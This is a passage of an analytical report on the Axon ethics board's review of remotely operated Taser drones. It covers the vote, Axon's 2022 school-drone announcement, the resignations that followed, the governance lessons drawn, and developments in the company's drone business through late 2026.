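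### How much a pilot could have shown

A small pilot would be a poor test of such estimates because it would involve very few fatal shootings. The rough calculation here uses figures from Mapping Police Violence because the Washington Post stopped its count in 2025, according to Truthout's *US Police Killed Someone Every 6.5 Hours on Average in 2024*. Mapping Police Violence counted 1,314 people killed by US police in 2025, 87 percent of them in incidents involving gunfire. In a population of about 340 million, that 87 percent amounts to roughly 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people.

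**Illustrative calculation: three average cities of 500,000 people each**

- Without drones, police would shoot and kill about 5 people a year (1.5 million × 0.34 ÷ 100,000).
- If drones prevented 57 percent of these deaths, there would be about 2.
- If drones had no effect, there would still be a 12 percent chance of 2 or fewer deaths in a given year, treating the shootings as independent random events.

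One year with fewer deaths would therefore prove little. Over three years, the expected number of deaths would fall from 15 to about 6, which would be hard to explain by chance. But this assumes that Axon's estimate is right and that a drone is always available. If drones prevented one death in five, the number would fall from 15 to 12, and a total that low would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even without drones. Yearly deaths also vary more in real cities than in this simple model. Long Beach, California, averaged about three police killings a year for twelve years and had none in 2025.

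Axon could have chosen cities with more shootings. Police in Orlando, Albuquerque and St. Louis killed a total of 24 people in 2025. But the cities where a pilot could show a benefit fastest might also be where the majority would least trust the police to follow the rules. And after an unusually bad year, deaths would probably fall even without the drones.

A pilot would have been much better at testing the majority's own argument than at showing how many lives ION would save. Every flight would have shown whether supervisors checked properly, operators stayed within the policy and the department published the video. The yes voters could fairly have said that this was worth learning on its own.

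### Who voted which way

The board never published how each member voted, but The Record identifies Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organizer in Chicago, as one of the four who voted yes. She later resigned with eight others. Friedman appears to have voted no, since he described the opponents as "a group of us."

Protocol reported that Rick Smith counted former police chiefs as supporters, presumably Carmen Best of Seattle and Charlie Beck of Los Angeles. Smith had a stake in the claim because he wanted the project to go ahead, but it fits Friedman's memory of the stories that police members told.

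The fourth yes vote is uncertain, partly because the sources disagree about the board's size. Friedman and colleagues say it had twelve members, which matches the twelve votes. If so, at least one of the nine members who resigned must have voted yes, as Jordan-McBride did, because there were eight no votes. But the Policing Project's June 2022 press release gives the number as thirteen, which fits nine members resigning and four staying. WIRED lists Best, Beck and Warren Stanley, a former California Highway Patrol commissioner, among four who did not sign the resignation letter, and Dastin and Dave name Giles Herdale as another member who stayed. In that case, one member may have missed the vote or abstained. Stanley seems the likeliest fourth yes, given his background, but Herdale or a second member who resigned could also have cast it.

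The remaining members' votes can't be reliably inferred from their employers. EFF opposes putting any weapon on a police robot, but its surveillance litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, sat on the board in a personal capacity. By January 2023 Jordan-McBride was working at the Policing Project, whose director, Friedman, had apparently voted the other way.

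## What Axon did with the recommendation

After the vote, Axon kept ION but did not go ahead with the pilot. Before the board had explained why it opposed the pilot, the company announced a much larger plan for Taser drones in schools and other public places.

The announcement followed a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers on May 24, 2022, as Barrett recounted in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022). On Tuesday, May 31, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. Protocol reported that Friedman called an emergency video meeting late that night and that the board had about 48 hours to respond. The board probably had somewhat less time, because the press release went out at 7:30 on Thursday morning,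 June 2.

Members urged Axon to wait. Friedman later told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. Friedman recalled in The Record that Smith knew how the vote had gone and was disappointed, but the board never got the chance to explain its reasons to him. It was only beginning to write a public report, due that fall. The board was partly at fault for not explaining sooner, because members had already spent a year on ION and could have sent Smith a two-page summary of the majority's reasons before the shooting.

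Axon disclosed the vote about 1,200 words into its press release, according to Protocol. The board then sent a response condemning the decision, and Axon tweeted the full response later that day, after heavy criticism of the plan. On Friday, Smith took questions on Reddit. On Monday, June 6, nine board members resigned, writing in a statement published by the Policing Project that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner."

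Axon paused the project at about the time nine board members resigned. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) dates the pause to Monday, after the resignations. Friedman and colleagues also describe it as a response to the resignations, but they date Smith's statement to Sunday, June 5. Perhaps the members had told Axon they were leaving before they announced it. Smith said that he had meant to start a conversation and that the reaction had given him a better sense of how complex the question was.

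### The school plan

Axon (2022) announced a three-part plan. The company would connect cameras in schools and businesses to the police through its partner Fusus, use virtual reality to train officers for mass shootings, and build a small Taser drone that could incapacitate a shooter in less than 60 seconds. It promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

Smith had described the idea in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. In a fictional attack on a daycare center, software recognizes the sound of gunfire, a small drone drops into the room, and police fire its Taser remotely, all within two seconds. In the 2022 release, he compared the drones to fire hydrants and sprinklers and said they might cost no more than fire suppression systems. He contrasted 3,500 US fire deaths in 2020 with 45,222 firearm deaths. But nearly all of the firearm deaths happened outside mass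 shootings, so drones in school ceilings would not have prevented them.

The plan differed from the board's pilot on almost every point:

| | Police pilot | School plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace a gun when approaching an armed person would endanger officers | Stop a mass shooter in less than 60 seconds |
| Place | A small number of cities, with police bringing the drone to the scene | Schools and other public places, with drones installed in advance |
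| Operator | A trained police operator at the scene, with a direct view where safe | An authorized remote operator, whose employer Axon did not specify |
| Check before firing | A supervisor confirms that the shot complies with policy | The operator decides |
| Cameras | Video from the drone | Video from the drone and from the building's own cameras |
| Board review | About a year, a full set of safeguards and a vote | A brief discussion, with no evaluation |

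Axon kept the principles it had brought to the ION review, and said agencies should publish their policies in advance and have an oversight committee review each incident. But the release left out most of the conditions the board had added, including the supervisor's lock-out, approval by a legislature, and an independent audit of any software that helped with aiming. The audit was relevant because Axon said its engineers would develop targeting algorithms. Axon also promised to work with legislators and regulators, so more safeguards might have come later.

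In one respect, a school shooting is a better case for a Taser drone than the one the board chose. Few people would object to using a Taser on someone who is shooting children, and the operator would have little doubt that the threat was serious enough. But most of the drones would sit in their buildings for years without such an emergency, and the people who controlled the drones and cameras could find other uses for them.

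The former members also doubted that the drones would work. Friedman and colleagues note that mass shooters often wear body armor, which can make a Taser useless, though they give no figure for how often. They questioned how a drone would reach the right room. In Uvalde, the gunman barricaded himself in a classroom while police waited down the hall for 70 minutes. Axon suggested cutting openings in doors for the drones to fly through.

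Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the police pilot, told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful." Nobody can predict which school a gunman will attack, so she wondered whether Axon would have to put a drone in every school in America, and what that would cost. Her reaction suggests the yes voters supported a specific, limited trial rather than Taser drones in general.

Surveillance was the other main objection. Friedman and colleagues cite research finding that schools often use surveillance to punish minor offenses, which leads to more suspensions, and that Black students are four times more likely to attend a heavily monitored school. Under Axon's plan, the owner of each camera would decide when to share its video. This would limit what police could see, but not what a school did with its own cameras. The chief executive of Fusus said that people and AI monitoring the cameras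 could identify a threat "before a shot is fired." To do so reliably, they would have to monitor the cameras all the time.

Danielle Citron, one of the nine who resigned, worried that the burden would fall on marginalized children and that a student might hack a drone. The former members also argued that fortifying schools would leave playgrounds, churches and supermarkets exposed and give lawmakers an excuse not to deal with guns. The last argument is a weaker objection to the drones themselves, since someone could support both the drones and stricter gun laws.

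### Did Axon break its commitment?

The resigning members accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Friedman and colleagues describe this commitment as a promise to consult the board "before making such announcements or decisions." The first operating principle is narrower, covering only technologies that Axon is "considering" and products that it is about to launch.

The duty to consult on technologies under consideration supports the board's position. The board's framework treated each use case separately, so a year spent on police standoffs did not count as discussing schools. Members had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use, but had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards for it. On June 2, Axon announced that it had "formally begun development," so it was already past considering the idea.

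Axon can more reasonably defend itself against the charge that it launched a product without consulting the board. Nothing was on sale, and the full system was two years away, which left time for advice. On Reddit, Smith wrote that the drone was still an idea rather than a product and that the ethics board would have a say. But Axon had promised the board a chance to discuss a technology at the idea stage, so this defense strengthens the charge that it failed to consult the board then. The defense also fits poorly with a press release that gave delivery dates.

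Axon had already decided to go ahead, and Friedman's repeated requests to wait did not change that decision. The company could reply that the principle set no minimum time and that two days still gave members an opportunity to discuss the plan. That might satisfy the principle's literal wording.

Axon was fairly open about the disagreement. It disclosed an embarrassing vote before the board had published anything, asked members to "re-engage and consider issuing further guidance," and circulated their criticism. Smith told Protocol he agreed many questions needed answers and said he had gone public "to broaden the discussion with many stakeholders." Citron still believed Smith sincerely wanted fewer people to die from gunfire.

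The value of a wider discussion justified going public eventually, but not that week. Smith could have waited a month, heard the majority's reasons and the board's view of schools, and then opened the discussion to everyone. Axon probably broke its commitment to consult on technologies it was considering, but not its commitment on launches.

### Weaknesses in the procedure

The dispute exposed weaknesses that Schuett and colleagues discuss in their paper on ethics boards. They warn that a company can delay giving its board information, and that a board unable to call meetings at short notice cannot respond adequately to emergencies. Axon's board could meet quickly, as Friedman's late-night call showed, but it had no right to make Axon wait. A better charter would bar the company from announcing a new use case until the board had reviewed it or a fixed period had passed.

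The board also needed a deadline for sending Axon the reasons for its vote. Members of Meta's Oversight Board receive the minutes within a week of a meeting. If Axon's board had faced the same deadline, and it voted on about May 13, Smith would have had its reasons by about May 20, four days before the Uvalde shooting.

Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board has more influence if it can speak directly to the company's board of directors, ideally to a committee responsible for risk. Axon's operating principles gave its ethics board no such channel. The advice on ION went to Smith, the chief executive, who, in Friedman's words, saw Taser drones as "one of his dreams." With a direct channel, the directors would have heard the case against the project from someone other than Smith, though they might still have agreed with him.

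A company can also agree by contract to be bound by an outside board's decisions, perhaps with financial penalties. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the directors could still override a decision by the same majority that the ethics board had reached. Under that rule, after a vote of eight to four, Axon's directors would have needed a two-thirds majority to approve the pilot. But a binding vote alone would not have stopped the school plan, because the ethics board had voted only on the police pilot. The contract would also have had to require a separate review of each new use. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to be bound by an outside board because it would reduce their power.

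Board members without a binding vote can still make their advice public or resign, and employees and shareholders can also put pressure on the company. At Axon, public criticism and the resignations apparently stopped the project within four days, which the vote had not done. But members can resign only once. Axon lost most of its critics on the board and remained free to restart the project.

Two people who worked on the review concluded that ethics boards need to be backed by law. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop," because law is where society decides what to forbid and require. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project attorney who worked with the board, found it "very problematic" to rely on companies to set up boards to address the harms of their own products. He also said that companies often sell police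 technology without independent tests of the benefits they claim.

The case for a law is strong here because the majority's main doubts were about the police, whom Axon's board could not regulate. A law could bind police departments and Axon's competitors as well as Axon. A board would still be useful, since Axon's board learned of ION in 2021, long before most legislators could have known about it, and worked out safeguards that a legislature could adopt.

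### The new council and the shareholder proposal

In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Schuett and colleagues put its size at eleven members in the United States and seven in the United Kingdom. Axon says the council's academics and community leaders advise on "a limited number of products per year" from the standpoint of racial equity and ethics. The old board did not vet every product either, but it had the right to discuss the risky ones under its operating principles.

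The new council also appears less independent than the old board. An Axon executive vice president leads it, although Axon calls it independent. By contrast, one of the old board's outside members chaired the ION review. The Markup found no reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website in September 2023. Axon declined to make members available for interviews and did not directly answer whether they were advising it on Taser drones. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the council was giving good advice in private.

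According to the Jubitz Family Foundation, an Oregon group that promotes nonviolent alternatives to conflict, the council also replaced Axon's Community Advisory Coalition. Axon had set up the coalition at the old board's urging and, in the June 2022 release, had promised to use it to evaluate how Taser drones would affect communities.

In 2023 the foundation put forward a shareholder proposal to end the development of Taser drones. It argued that the school announcement showed a "tremendous failure" of Axon's self-governance, and that the drones could harm children and expose the company to lawsuits and reputational damage. It also complained that Smith had still not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon opposed the proposal, arguing that remotely operated weapons could save lives. The Markup did not report the vote count, but Axon told the outlet in September 2023 that it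 was still exploring the idea in research and development.

### Where the project stands in late 2026

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In January 2023, the week the former members' report came out, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference in Las Vegas. Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product, and a long way off. That April, it described armed robots as an "early concept" for the longer term. In July, it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots. Some of its machines could distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle.

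Axon does not appear to sell a Taser drone as of late 2026, but its clearest statements on the subject are three years old. In its 2022–2023 annual report, Axon said it had not shipped one to any client and pledged never to build "lethal" drones. Its spokesperson told The Markup in September 2023 that the company had none for sale, and that interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drones could save officers and the public. That description sounds closer to the police use the board had reviewed than to the school plan, which Axon had promised to complete in 2024.

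Meanwhile, Axon has expanded its business in unarmed drones. On November 5, 2026, it announced a further $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, a US drone maker. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reported that the deal would add about 20 percent to Axon's stake in Skydio and make Axon its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The companies expected to complete the transactions in late 2026 and early 2027. Page's *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (2026) reported that they had considered a full acquisition, but that Axon will hold a minority stake without voting rights and Skydio will keep control of its defense business.

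The two companies sell a service called Drone as First Responder, in which a remote pilot sends a drone to an emergency call. Axon promotes it as a way to see what is happening before officers arrive. In an August 2026 article in Techdirt's *drone as first responder*, Beryl Lipton reported that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received the federal waivers these programs need as of February. Regulators had issued more waivers in the ten months to February than in the previous seven years.

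The Skydio deal covers drone distribution and investment, but it could make a Taser drone easier to introduce later. Axon designed ION as a module for different drones, and many departments may soon have both suitable aircraft and trained remote pilots. Those departments would then need only the weapon and permission to use it, which makes the rules on permission more urgent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants legislators to set those rules before police start using armed drones. In June, Guariglia (2026) warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that towns, states and the federal government had little time left to act. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published on November 30, Guariglia (2026) described what a ban should contain and wrote that many lawmakers and residents were realizing they had no legal protection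 from armed police drones and robots. A ban would go further than the ethics board's safeguards, which would have let a legislature authorize Taser drones for its own police.
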